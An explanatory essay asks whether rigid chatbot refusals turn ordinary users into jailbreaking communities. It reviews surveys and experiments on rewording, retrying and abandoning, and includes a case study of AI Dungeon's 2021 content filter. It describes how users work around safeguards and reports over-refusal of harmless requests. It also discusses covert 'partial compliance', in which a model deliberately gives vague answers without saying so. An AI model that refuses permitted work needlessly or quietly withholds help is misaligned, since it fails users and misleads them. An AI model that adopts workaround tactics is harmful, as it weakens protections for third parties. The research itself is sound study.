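# How user communities form to get around chatbot safeguards, and what that does to safety

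## Refusals, false positives and the claim that they create opponents

Companies set their own limits on what their AI chatbots will produce. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, for example, decline some requests about weapons, hacking, sex or self-harm. Some users give up when they meet a refusal, and some reword the question and try again. Since 2021, others have formed groups around text games, general assistants, companion chatbots and image generators to collect, test and share methods for defeating the restrictions.

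People disagree about why these groups form. One explanation is that a provider turns some ordinary users into opponents by bluntly refusing enough harmless requests. Another is that determined people would attack any safeguard, and refusals only reveal them. Refusing less often and more helpfully can improve safety if the first explanation is right, but would mostly make attacks easier if the second is.

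### What a safeguard is and where it sits

In the broad sense, a safeguard is anything a provider adds to stop a chatbot from producing certain content. This includes account rules, since suspending an account stops a user just as a refusal does. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, as technical measures that developers use to keep people from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

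The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards by where they sit in the system. Some are built into the model through safety training, in which developers adjust it until it declines certain requests on its own. Others surround the model, mainly classifiers, separate models that label requests or replies as allowed or not. Access rules let vetted people use a less restricted system. Maintenance means fixing weaknesses quickly once someone finds them.

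Classifiers can be layered. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute and screens every exchange using the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier.

A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive, and a pattern of them is called over-refusal. False positives can baffle users because text they never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic's checks on its most capable public models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The same page calls these safeguards "intentionally broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What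 is protein?" set one off the day after the model's announcement.

### Ways of declining a request

A refusal is a reply in which the chatbot declines all or part of a request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of refusal, alongside full compliance. The table adds fallback, in which the provider passes a flagged request to a weaker or more cautious model.

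| Response | What the user receives | What the user learns about the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | Nothing beyond "I can't answer that" | That it exists |
| Explained refusal | A reason, but no help | Why it exists |
| Redirection | An offer of help on a safer, related topic | That it exists |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable specifics | Possibly nothing |
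| Fallback | An answer from another model | Depends on whether the provider shows a notice |

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer with no statement of refusal, so a user may not realise that anything is missing. This differs from a partial answer that openly marks what it leaves out. Fallback to another model can also be open or hidden. Anthropic shows a notice, labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it, and lets users turn switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

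A rigid refusal ignores context and gives no usable reason, partial help or route of appeal. Often the rigidity only shows over several turns. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), when a chatbot repeated its refusals word for word, the conversation reached an "interactional dead end", where the user either escalated or left. Being rigid is a separate fault from being mistaken. A provider can be right to refuse a would-be poisoner even if it does so rigidly, or it can block a chemistry student by mistake while giving reasons and a way to complain. The claim that refusals create opponents mostly concerns harmless people who get rigid refusals.

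Such people usually try a workaround next, which is any change a user makes after a refusal to get the answer, including innocent rewording. A jailbreak is an input written to make a chatbot produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The boundary between the two is blurry in practice, and providers encourage some workarounds that fall near it. Anthropic, for example, tells users with a blocked request that editing the message before retrying often helps. A further step is an adversarial community, a group that collects, tests and shares jailbreaks and treats the safeguard as an opponent.

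### What the restrictions are for

Whether a restriction still serves its purpose depends on which purpose the provider had, and there are at least four.

The best-known reason for refusals is to deny people dangerous help. Anthropic cites large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons as the reason for its strictest classifiers. A single success in either area could be catastrophic, which is the main argument for tolerating many false positives.

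Other restrictions protect the user, for instance someone in a suicidal crisis. These are unusual because the refusal itself can do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that a chatbot that has acted as a confidant and then abruptly switches to a scripted disclaimer may leave a distressed user isolated, and so raise the risk of the physical harm the disclaimer was meant to prevent. The paper bases this argument on users' descriptions and theory, and does not measure how often such harm occurs.

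Filters also need to protect people outside the conversation, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger wants to turn into a nude, or a man whose address someone is trying to find. These people can't appeal the outcome, and a filter that annoys the user may still be protecting them.

Finally, some refusals serve legal or commercial purposes, such as enforcing copyright and age limits or protecting the provider's own product. Anthropic uses its classifiers against biological misuse and also against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. Users who accept a block meant to prevent an epidemic might be less willing to accept one that protects market share, but they can't tell which kind they have met if the refusal gives no reason.

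### Reactance

The psychological basis of the claim is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that one feels has been taken away. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the idea in 1966. *Counterfinality*, a paper on why costly means can look attractive, gives an example. When Dade County in Florida banned products containing phosphates in 1972, people smuggled phosphate detergent in from neighbouring counties or bought it in vast quantities. People in Miami, which was under the ban, also rated the detergent as more effective than people in Tampa, which wasn't. Few of the people who got around the ban can have had any quarrel with the county before it.

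It is less clear why a ban should have this effect. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) note that two reviews covering more than fifty years of research still found reactance puzzling. They propose that people mentally link actions to goals, and that an action that harms one goal comes to seem more useful for another, just as ice cream seems more enjoyable the worse it is for a diet. If they are right, offering another way to reach the same goal should make the forbidden one less attractive. For chatbots, this would favour redirection and fallback over a bare "no", provided the alternative serves what the user wanted.

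Explaining a refusal may reduce reactance less than one would hope. In *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015) asked 57 students in Salzburg to imagine phoning a landlord about a flat. In one version he turned them down for being students and hung up; in another he also apologised and described bad experiences with earlier student tenants. Reactance averaged 3.84 on a five-point scale without the explanation and 3.78 with it, against 2.19 among students who imagined getting the flat. The explanation did delay the rise in heart rate. With about nineteen people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a landlord who interrupts before explaining himself is an imperfect model of a courteous refusal.

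Some evidence suggests that chatbots provoke the same feeling. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people acted out everyday choices, such as ordering a burger, and showed more reactance to a chatbot that bluntly told them what to do than to a polite one. However, the chatbot was giving advice and did not withhold anything.

Reactance theory also gives a reason to doubt that softer safeguards are always safer. Schumpe and Leander describe a model in which reactance is weakest when getting around a restriction is either very easy or impossible, and stronger in between. Current chatbot safeguards are in between. The AI Security Institute found that every system it tested could be bypassed in some way, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. On this model, a filter that gives way on the fifth rewording may provoke close to the most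 reactance, and a provider could reduce it by making the filter much stronger.

### The claim in four parts

Reactance is a state of one person. Getting from there to an organised group, and from the group to a loss of safety, takes several more steps, and each of them could fail while the others hold:

1. *Rigid refusals push harmless users into sharing workarounds.* A test would compare similar users who met different kinds or amounts of refusal, and look at what they then passed on to others.
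2. *Sharing turns exploration into opposition.* The same people would have to change over time, from wanting one particular answer to wanting to beat the safeguard.
3. *Providers respond in ways that burden everyone.* The measures would have to fall on users who never tried a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks would have to be what prompted them.
4. *The original safety goal suffers.* More dangerous help would get out, or the people whom the restriction protects would end up worse off.

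Ordinary users share workarounds even when they haven't been refused anything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that about 8% of the discussions it studied concerned custom prompts or instructions to make ChatGPT flatter its users less. These users were sharing remedies for a habit that irritated them. So sharing is a weak sign of hostility, and a count of shared workarounds can't by itself show that refusals caused them.

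Some of Anthropic's measures burden harmless users as well as attackers. Anthropic charges users for some requests that its classifiers refuse before any output appears, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks. A harmless user who trips the same classifier pays too, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it reports the fewest false positives. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic also required every user of Claude Fable 5 to accept 30-day retention of prompts and outputs. It is still unclear whether attacks on the safeguards led to that requirement.

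The complaint that refusals work against safety comes most often from computer security. Limits meant for malicious hackers now hinder legitimate defenders, according to OODA Loop's trade-press brief *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that attackers can choose a less restricted model instead of jailbreaking one, while most defenders depend on the restricted services. Talos belongs to a security vendor with an interest in the matter. Its argument also weakens part of the claim, because if attackers have moved to other models, communities that jailbreak the restricted ones matter less to them.

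### The rival account

The rival explanation is that the groups would exist anyway, because some people want the forbidden material, others enjoy breaking things, and a safeguard gives both a target. The motives users report fit this at least partly. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), people said they jailbroke chatbots to explore boundaries, to entertain themselves, and to get information that a chatbot had refused to give.

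Some users are hostile to a chatbot even when it hasn't refused them anything. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. In 21% of the conversations, participants trolled the bot or were hostile to it, by cursing, dismissing it or trying to jailbreak it. Some of them seem to have arrived already hostile, but the bot's behavior probably mattered too. Hostility fell from 29% of conversations in the first wave of the study to 11% in the second, after the researchers changed the bot's approach. A drop that large suggests that a chatbot's manner makes a difference, though the participants may have differed between waves, and most of what the researchers counted as hostile was probably not jailbreaking.

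The two accounts predict different things when a provider changes its rules. If refusals create opponents, a sudden tightening should bring in people with no history of attacking safeguards, and a loosening should lead many of them to leave. If refusals only reveal existing opponents, the membership should stay much the same, and the group should move on to whatever is still forbidden. Both accounts can be true of different members of one group, so it matters what share of the members each one describes.

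### A hypothetical example

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, each with a different person, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 950 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. About 91% of the 10,940 people blocked would have meant no harm, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

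Now suppose that a workaround starts to circulate. All 950 blocked attackers use it, and so does a tenth of the blocked harmless group, which is 999 people. If only attackers used it, the provider could ban every user. But slightly more than half of the 1,949 users are harmless, and a ban would hit them too. Using the workaround is still a strong warning sign, since it raises the chance that a user means harm from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 2.

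Real filters differ from this one. In 2025 automated tests, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% without the classifiers, so the example's catch rate is realistic for that kind of input. Its false-positive rate is too high. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* gives 0.38% for the earlier classifiers, about 1 legitimate query in 260, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for their successor. With everything else in the example unchanged, and with that last figure standing in for a false-positive rate, the results are these:

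| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless share of all blocked | Harmless share of workaround users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,990 | 91% | 51% |
| 0.38% | 3,796 | 80% | 29% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 34% | 5% |

Greater precision therefore weakens the claim a great deal, though how much depends on how rare harmful requests are. If only 100 requests in a million were harmful, instead of 1,000, about 84% of the people blocked by even the filter in the bottom row would be harmless, and they would make up roughly a third of the workaround's users.

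The share of refused harmless users who take up the workaround is also uncertain. One in ten is a guess, and the two accounts imply different figures. If the share were one in a hundred with the original 1% filter, harmless people would be about a tenth of the workaround's users, and banning everyone who uses it would mostly affect attackers.

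## What people do when a chatbot refuses: surveys and experiments

### How many users try again

A survey gives a rough idea of how many ordinary users try to get round a refusal. In June and July 2024, Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. A little over a third used a chatbot at least once a week. After quality checks, the researchers had full answers from 906 of these weekly users, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT.

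Grosse and Ebert asked people whether a chatbot had ever refused to do something. Of the 834 people whose answers they report, 483 said never, 186 said once and 165 said several times. They then asked the 351 who had been refused whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused. Two thirds of them (231 people, or 28% of the 834) said yes, and about half of those had tried more than once.

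The researchers count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits as jailbreaking, so the 231 include people who only reworded an innocent question. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another knew that the chatbot had misread the request. People who tested an early draft of the survey also found the jailbreaking questions unclear. The researchers rewrote the questions, but respondents may still have had quite different things in mind.

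Three motives were almost equally common: 129 people wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, 121 wanted entertainment and 120 wanted specific information, each 13 to 14% of the full sample. Some 103 people gave more than one reason. Nearly half of those who tried to get round a refusal didn't name wanting the information as a reason, which gives the rival account some support. However, respondents chose from a short list that didn't include annoyance at the refusal, so someone who acted out of reactance would probably have ticked "exploring boundaries" or "seeking information".

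The survey can't show that refusals lead people to jailbreak chatbots. The researchers asked only people who had already experienced a refusal about jailbreaking, so there is no comparison group. Comparing people who had experienced one refusal with people who had experienced many would help a little, but the cause could still run the other way, because people who like testing limits will get more refusals.

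Grosse and Ebert found no clear profile of the people who try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Women made up 42% of the sample but 26% of those who had tried. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about chatbots tried more often, and so did both very new and very long-standing users. But when Grosse and Ebert put these traits into a single regression model, none predicted who would try.

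"Two thirds" is the share of people who tried a workaround at least once, not the share of refusals that led to one. Someone who accepted nineteen refusals and reworded the twentieth request counts as having tried. Rewording a question is also much easier than finding and using a jailbreak that strangers have posted, so probably far fewer refused users would use one.

### Leaving, resending and rewording

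Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of faulty memory, but simply comparing refused users with everyone else could mislead, because people who ask for risky things may be unusually persistent or unusually casual to begin with. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addresses this by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. A model normally picks each word partly by chance, so it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If two people send almost the same prompt and, by chance, only one is refused, a difference in what they do next is probably due to the refusal.

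Kireyev analyzed conversations with 15 models from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, keeping only prompts that an automated moderation tool scored as at least slightly risky. Kireyev matched similar prompts, adjusted statistically for their content and risk score, and measured whether the user wrote anything more after the chatbot's first reply.

Some models appeared in more than one pool of conversations, giving 19 combinations of model and pool, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of these, GPT-3.5-turbo in a pool of mostly risky prompts, refused users were an estimated 8.2 points more likely to write again, but the margin of error included a drop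 of 5.9 points. Kireyev attributes the estimate to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

So refusals that clearly affect a conversation tend to end it, which is some evidence against the idea that refusals mostly make people keep trying. Other work that Kireyev cites is consistent with this. Li and colleagues found in 2020 that about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot came after a single error that blocked progress, and 90% came after three or fewer such errors.

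This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the measure counts all further messages alike, whether they are retries, complaints or a happy user's request for the next chapter. A refusal could reduce the happy requests and increase the retries, and the two changes would partly cancel out. Second, people who leave a conversation may not have given up, since they can open a new one and try there.

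WildChat users who revised a request for a story usually did so in a new conversation. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, extracted 275,635 story requests from WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to OpenAI's models. About 44% of the requests were for explicit content, mostly sexual. The researchers grouped near-identical requests into trees that show how a prompt changed from one attempt to the next. In 94.2% of cases, the earlier version of a revised prompt was in a different conversation. Kireyev's measure would count a user who reacted to a refusal in this way as gone. Most of these revisions probably had nothing to do with refusals, so the size of the error is unclear.

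Some users send the refused request again, as in Kireyev's GPT-3.5-turbo conversations. Retrying takes almost no effort, and it sometimes works because the reply depends partly on chance. When a second attempt gets a different answer, users learn to retry after a refusal.

Some users reword a request after a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined undergraduates' chat logs, in which about 7% of the annotated turns were replies where ChatGPT said it couldn't do something. One student asked it to answer a job-interview question, and it replied that it had no personal qualifications. The student then asked how one might answer such a question and, within two turns, got an outline and a sample answer. Conversations were very unlikely to end at such a reply, which the researchers attributed to this kind of rewording. Some students did leave, however, and these replies were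 associated with less use of ChatGPT later.

The students' logs and Kireyev's differ on whether people stay, perhaps because a student with an assignment has more reason to persist than someone trying out a free chatbot. The students had also mostly run into stated limitations of the software. Unlike those limitations, a refusal on safety grounds often implies that the user has asked for something improper, so people may resent it more.

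### Reasons, repetition and tone

If users were dissatisfied mainly because they didn't know why a chatbot refused, providers could easily fix much of the problem by giving reasons. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* with 599 people in the United States. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and physics, and watched a prepared reply to each appear as if a chatbot were typing it. Some replies were correct answers and some were hallucinations (plausible but false answers). In four of the five conditions, some replies were refusals.

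| Condition | Participants | Refusals among 18 replies | Average satisfaction with a refusal (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 121 | 0 | – |
| Few, unexplained | 120 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Few, explained | 120 | 2 | 1.91 |
| Many, unexplained | 120 | 4 | 1.24 |
| Many, explained | 118 | 4 | 1.41 |

Explaining refusals clearly helped when they were rare, but when they were twice as common, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Even the highest-rated refusals scored below 2 on a five-point scale, and participants who saw a few explained refusals were slightly less satisfied overall with the replies they received than participants who saw none (3.21 against 3.38).

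Each refusal included a short explanation that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants in the "many" condition saw each reason twice, and by the second time it may have seemed formulaic. Nahar and colleagues didn't test this, but if it is correct, providers would do better to write reasons that fit each request than to attach a stock sentence to every refusal.

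Participants preferred hallucinations to refusals, although they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. So satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. Disliking individual refusals didn't lead participants to dislike the system, as they rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness about the same in all five conditions. The exception was people with a strong need for cognitive closure, who dislike being left in uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did.

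It is uncertain how far these findings apply to chatbot safeguards. The refusals came from a lack of knowledge, and the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing when they didn't get an answer. The refusal rates, 11% and 22%, are also far above the false-positive rates Anthropic reports for its classifiers, though someone who writes erotic fiction or analyses malware might well be refused that often.

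The experiment asked participants whether they would use the system in future, and whether AI refusals in general made them feel frustrated or disengaged. People who had seen explanations held less negative views of refusals afterwards. Participants couldn't reply to the chatbot, and the experiment didn't measure whether people would reword their requests, leave or look for a workaround.

Wester and colleagues (2024) found similar reactions to unexplained refusals in an earlier, smaller experiment that Nahar and colleagues build on. People found brief denials without a justification more frustrating, less useful and less appropriate than informative ones.

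Tone also matters, at least when a chatbot gives advice. Besides the direct and polite chatbots, Cox and colleagues tested a third that seemed to let its disapproval slip, starting to criticise the user's choice, hesitating, and then correcting itself with a gentler suggestion. On seven-point scales, the polite chatbot provoked the least anger (1.73, against 2.45 for the direct one and 2.39 for the one that slipped) and seemed the least threatening to people's freedom (2.00, against 2.75 and 2.83 for the other two). Participants also found it the most persuasive, but several called it boring.

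The result for the third chatbot may be the most useful for people who write refusals. Its suggestions were mild in the end, but it made people about as angry as the blunt chatbot did. A polite refusal that hints the user has bad intentions could have the same effect.

But these chatbots only commented on users' choices and withheld nothing, which probably matters for workarounds. A participant told to skip the burger could still order it, so there was no restriction to get around. The scenarios also described people who had already resolved to eat better or travel sustainably, so the chatbot was holding them to their own resolution. A refusal imposes the provider's rule, and the user can get the answer only by changing the request or going elsewhere. Reactance is presumably stronger in that situation, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

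Polite refusals may also reduce anger more than they reduce persistence. Cox and colleagues review an earlier study by Johnson and colleagues on refusing a request from a friend. Refusals softened with words like "could" and "may" came across as polite, but they didn't necessarily stop people from asking again.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* suggests that a chatbot should treat a refusal as the start of a repair by acknowledging the user's point of view and proposing an alternative, much as people do when they turn each other down. This could plausibly help someone who can reach their goal in other ways, but it would do little for someone who wants exactly what the chatbot is withholding.

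### Giving part of the answer

Zheng and colleagues compared their four kinds of refusal with full answers in an experiment with 480 Americans, who rated 3,840 replies in total. Each participant used four chatbots and adopted an assigned motive for every question. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes played either a humorist compiling a light-hearted book or someone looking for material to offend a group of people. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants rated, among other things, how helpful and how frustrating each reply was and whether they would use the chatbot again.

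Every kind of refusal got lower ratings than a full answer, and direct refusals got the lowest. Partial compliance, which means giving a deliberately vague answer, reduced positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explained refusals and redirection fell in between, with explained refusals getting slightly better ratings than redirection.

The assigned motive had little effect on participants' ratings, which depended much more on whether the reply matched their expectations. Where motive did make a difference, participants in a malicious role reacted more negatively to a refusal than those in a harmless role. One would expect the reverse if unfairness were the main source of anger. But the participants were acting, and someone pretending to be a humorist loses no real work when a chatbot wrongly refuses a request. The researchers also couldn't check whether people stayed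 in their roles.

Partial compliance could reduce workarounds even if it didn't make users more satisfied, because a user who doesn't notice that something is missing has no refusal to get round. But users might find out later, for example by comparing notes with others, and conclude that the chatbot deceives them. The experiment didn't test this, because each participant gave a rating right after a single exchange. Zheng and colleagues did find that developers weren't using the method much in 2025. Nine models they tested rarely chose partial compliance, and the reward models they examined, which score replies during training, often ranked it last.

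OpenAI changed its training in a related way with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company's earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or decline, so the response depended on how the request was worded. In one of their examples, the older model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting fireworks material, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details.

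A safeguard that depends on wording blocks harmless people who phrase things badly, and anyone can get past it by learning to phrase things well. So even an innocent user who gets an answer by rewording a question has learned something about defeating the safeguard.

Safe completion moves the judgement from the request to the reply. During training, an automated grader gives each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is their product:

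reward = *h* × *s*

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for declining or a safer alternative. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, and a general overview with safer alternatives scores 1 and 0.6. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.1 for the refusal and 0.6 for the overview. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 gets a total of 0, however helpful it is. The formula still allows some trade-offs, since a fully helpful reply with a slight violation, scoring 0.7 for safety, would get 0.7 and beat the safe overview.

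Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training, while the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. An automated grader scored the models' replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could serve good or bad ends and by 10 points on malicious ones. In the first pair, safety improved on the ambiguous requests and stayed about level on the others, with a small decline on malicious ones. The researchers argue that the additional unsafe replies were probably less severe.

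People then compared replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which reply:

| Model | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model trained on safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These results are encouraging because the gain in helpfulness doesn't seem to have reduced safety. But OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and part of the improvement in the automated scores follows from how it defined them. Its four-point helpfulness scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, so any model that adds a relevant suggestion will score higher. The human reviewers hadn't written the prompts and didn't need the answers, so the tests didn't show whether the original users would have accepted the safe completion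 or reworded the request to get the rest.

Safe completions are more open than Zheng's partial compliance. In the fireworks example, GPT-5 openly declines to give the specifics and offers help with things like safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. That is more honest, but it also tells a determined user exactly what is missing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general shift towards explanations and safer alternatives, and proposes a similar technique that keeps a model's refusals in place while making them more constructive.

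### From annoyance to membership

Researchers have repeatedly measured users' dissatisfaction with refusals, using thousands of ratings and, in one study, about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' replies. In that study, by Pasch (2025), refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for other replies, according to Kireyev, who notes that the analysis made no causal adjustment. Much less is known about what people do after a second or third attempt fails. To join a jailbreaking group, a refused user has to look for help, find the group and decide to stay, and none of these experiments followed anyone that far.

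Average dissatisfaction may be a poor guide to whether these groups form, because a group needs very few of the people who meet refusals. Suppose one refused user in 1,000 joins a group. The British survey included 351 people who had met a refusal, so the expected number of members among them would be about 0.35, and the survey would most likely have found none. Among 10 million refused users there would be 10,000 members, enough for a large and active forum. Halving the average user's annoyance might reduce that number a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the people who join are the most annoyed or the most curious.

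Interviews with early jailbreakers can record how members say they came to join a group. But because these interviews include only people who joined, they can't be used to estimate how many others met the same refusals and did nothing.

Conversation logs might contain evidence of people sharing prompts. Deshmukh and colleagues often found near-identical story prompts from different IP addresses. People may have passed some of these around on Discord or a forum. The researchers thought it simpler to assume that one person was using several networks or hiding an address, so they merged such addresses and treated each cluster as one user. That was reasonable for studying how people revise stories, but it would also hide a group of people using the same prompt.

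Kireyev's method could be extended to test the missing step. Researchers would spend some months following people who happened to get a refusal and people who happened to get an answer to nearly the same request, and check which of them later used prompts that were circulating in jailbreak forums at the time. Public logs don't identify users well enough for this. A provider could use its own account records, but it couldn't track users who moved to a competitor's chatbot or to a model running on a home computer.

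## AI Dungeon's content filter, 2021

The experiments did not track whether people joined groups after a chatbot refused them. AI Dungeon's players had already been talking on Reddit and Discord for more than a year when the game began refusing requests in April 2021. Within days, many had turned against the company that made it.

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a startup in Utah, launched it in December 2019. The game had 100,000 players in its first week and over a million after six weeks, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. It first ran on a model OpenAI had released for anyone to use. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI sold as a service. Because OpenAI could withdraw that service, it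 now had a say in what players could write.

### Before the filter

Sex was part of AI Dungeon from the start. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) recounts that some players valued the model's fluency in writing about sex, while others complained that it brought the subject up unprompted. In the game's early months, players also posted warnings that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

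Latitude offered an optional "safe mode" that screened out certain words, and it banned players when it learned they had used the game to produce sexual content about children. Otherwise it mostly left players alone. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. As late as February 2021, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company would rather help players avoid unwanted content than clamp down on it.

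The players' reactance was probably stronger because they had enjoyed the freedom for over a year, in some cases as paying subscribers, and so had lost more than someone who opens a new chatbot and finds it restricted.

### What OpenAI demanded

OpenAI told Wired that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, an apology to players written after the company had changed suppliers, says that Latitude noticed early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself.

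OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit the material, a change Latitude says it agreed with. To comply, Latitude chose to build its own filter in a very short time rather than adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude adds that OpenAI's terms required it to have people read players' stories, and that it faced a real risk of losing access to the model.

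Latitude is the only source for the details of the choice, and it had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. But OpenAI's statement confirms that OpenAI demanded quick action. Any choice Latitude had was gone by early May, when an OpenAI spokesperson said Latitude must now use OpenAI's filtering technology.

### What players learned, and when

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling anyone outside the company. When the filter blocked a passage, the game displayed an error message that the AI didn't know what to say. This was a very rigid form of refusal, because it gave no reason and made a rule look like a technical fault. Players compared notes and soon worked out that the errors came up in sexual stories involving minors or animals. The moderators of the game's forums hadn't been told about the test either, so they couldn't explain the errors.

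Latitude published a blog post the next day. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quotes the company's admission that it had given the community no warning. In the post, Latitude said the filter targeted sexual content involving minors and promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity. It also said it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law.

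Latitude then explained on Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if the filter had flagged a story by mistake, but might go through the same player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Walton told Vice that staff looked only at the "very few cases" that broke the rules. This can't have been quite right, because a reviewer has to read a flagged passage to find out whether it breaks the rules. The more often the filter flagged stories by mistake, the more harmless private writing staff would read.

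On 28 April players learned that their stories had also been accessible to outsiders. Symmetrical Data Security's *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021) reproduces a report by a security researcher known as AetherDevSecOps. On 18 April he had found a flaw that let anyone copy unpublished stories in bulk, and he gathered about 343,000 adventures in a few hours. He told Latitude on 19 April and published once the company had fixed the flaw. He had found the same flaw once before, and wrote that he was using the report as leverage because reporting it quietly the first time hadn't worked.

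### What the filter caught

The filter's best-known false positive was the phrase "8-year-old laptop". A player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word, and that in another story it had stopped the player's character, a mother, from hugging her children goodbye before work. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* reports another false positive, a line about a British boy in a green jacket. Players also posted screenshots of passages that the filter plainly should have stopped but hadn't.

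Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist. That would explain why it both missed prohibited stories and flagged harmless ones, since matching words can't establish whether an age refers to a child or a laptop. The error rate isn't known, but prohibited stories were presumably rare, so a filter this crude probably flagged mostly harmless ones.

The first version of the system also banned players automatically, and Latitude concedes that some of the bans were mistakes. Community members then discovered unsafe material in the text that Latitude had used to adapt the model to adventure stories. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data of its own. So the game could write prohibited passages that players hadn't asked for, and Latitude acknowledges that the system banned some players for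 them.

The researcher analysed what players had typed in 188,000 adventures from four days in April. He found explicit sexual words in 31.4% of them and words that were at least unsuitable for work in 46.3%. Because he counted adventures, with up to five from each player, these figures don't support his conclusion that almost half of the user base was involved in such stories. The share of players is unknown, but evidently many had written something they wouldn't want a Latitude employee to read.

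### Which grievance drove the revolt

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Grievance | When it became public |
| --- | --- |
| Blocks without notice or explanation | 26 April |
| Staff reading flagged private stories | 27 April |
| A flaw that exposed every story | 28 April |
| Private excerpts on the forum 4chan | By 27 May |

The researcher's report dates the filter's launch a day later, but the order of events is the same. The data exposure can't have started the revolt, which was already under way, though it must have made Latitude's promises about careful review harder to believe.

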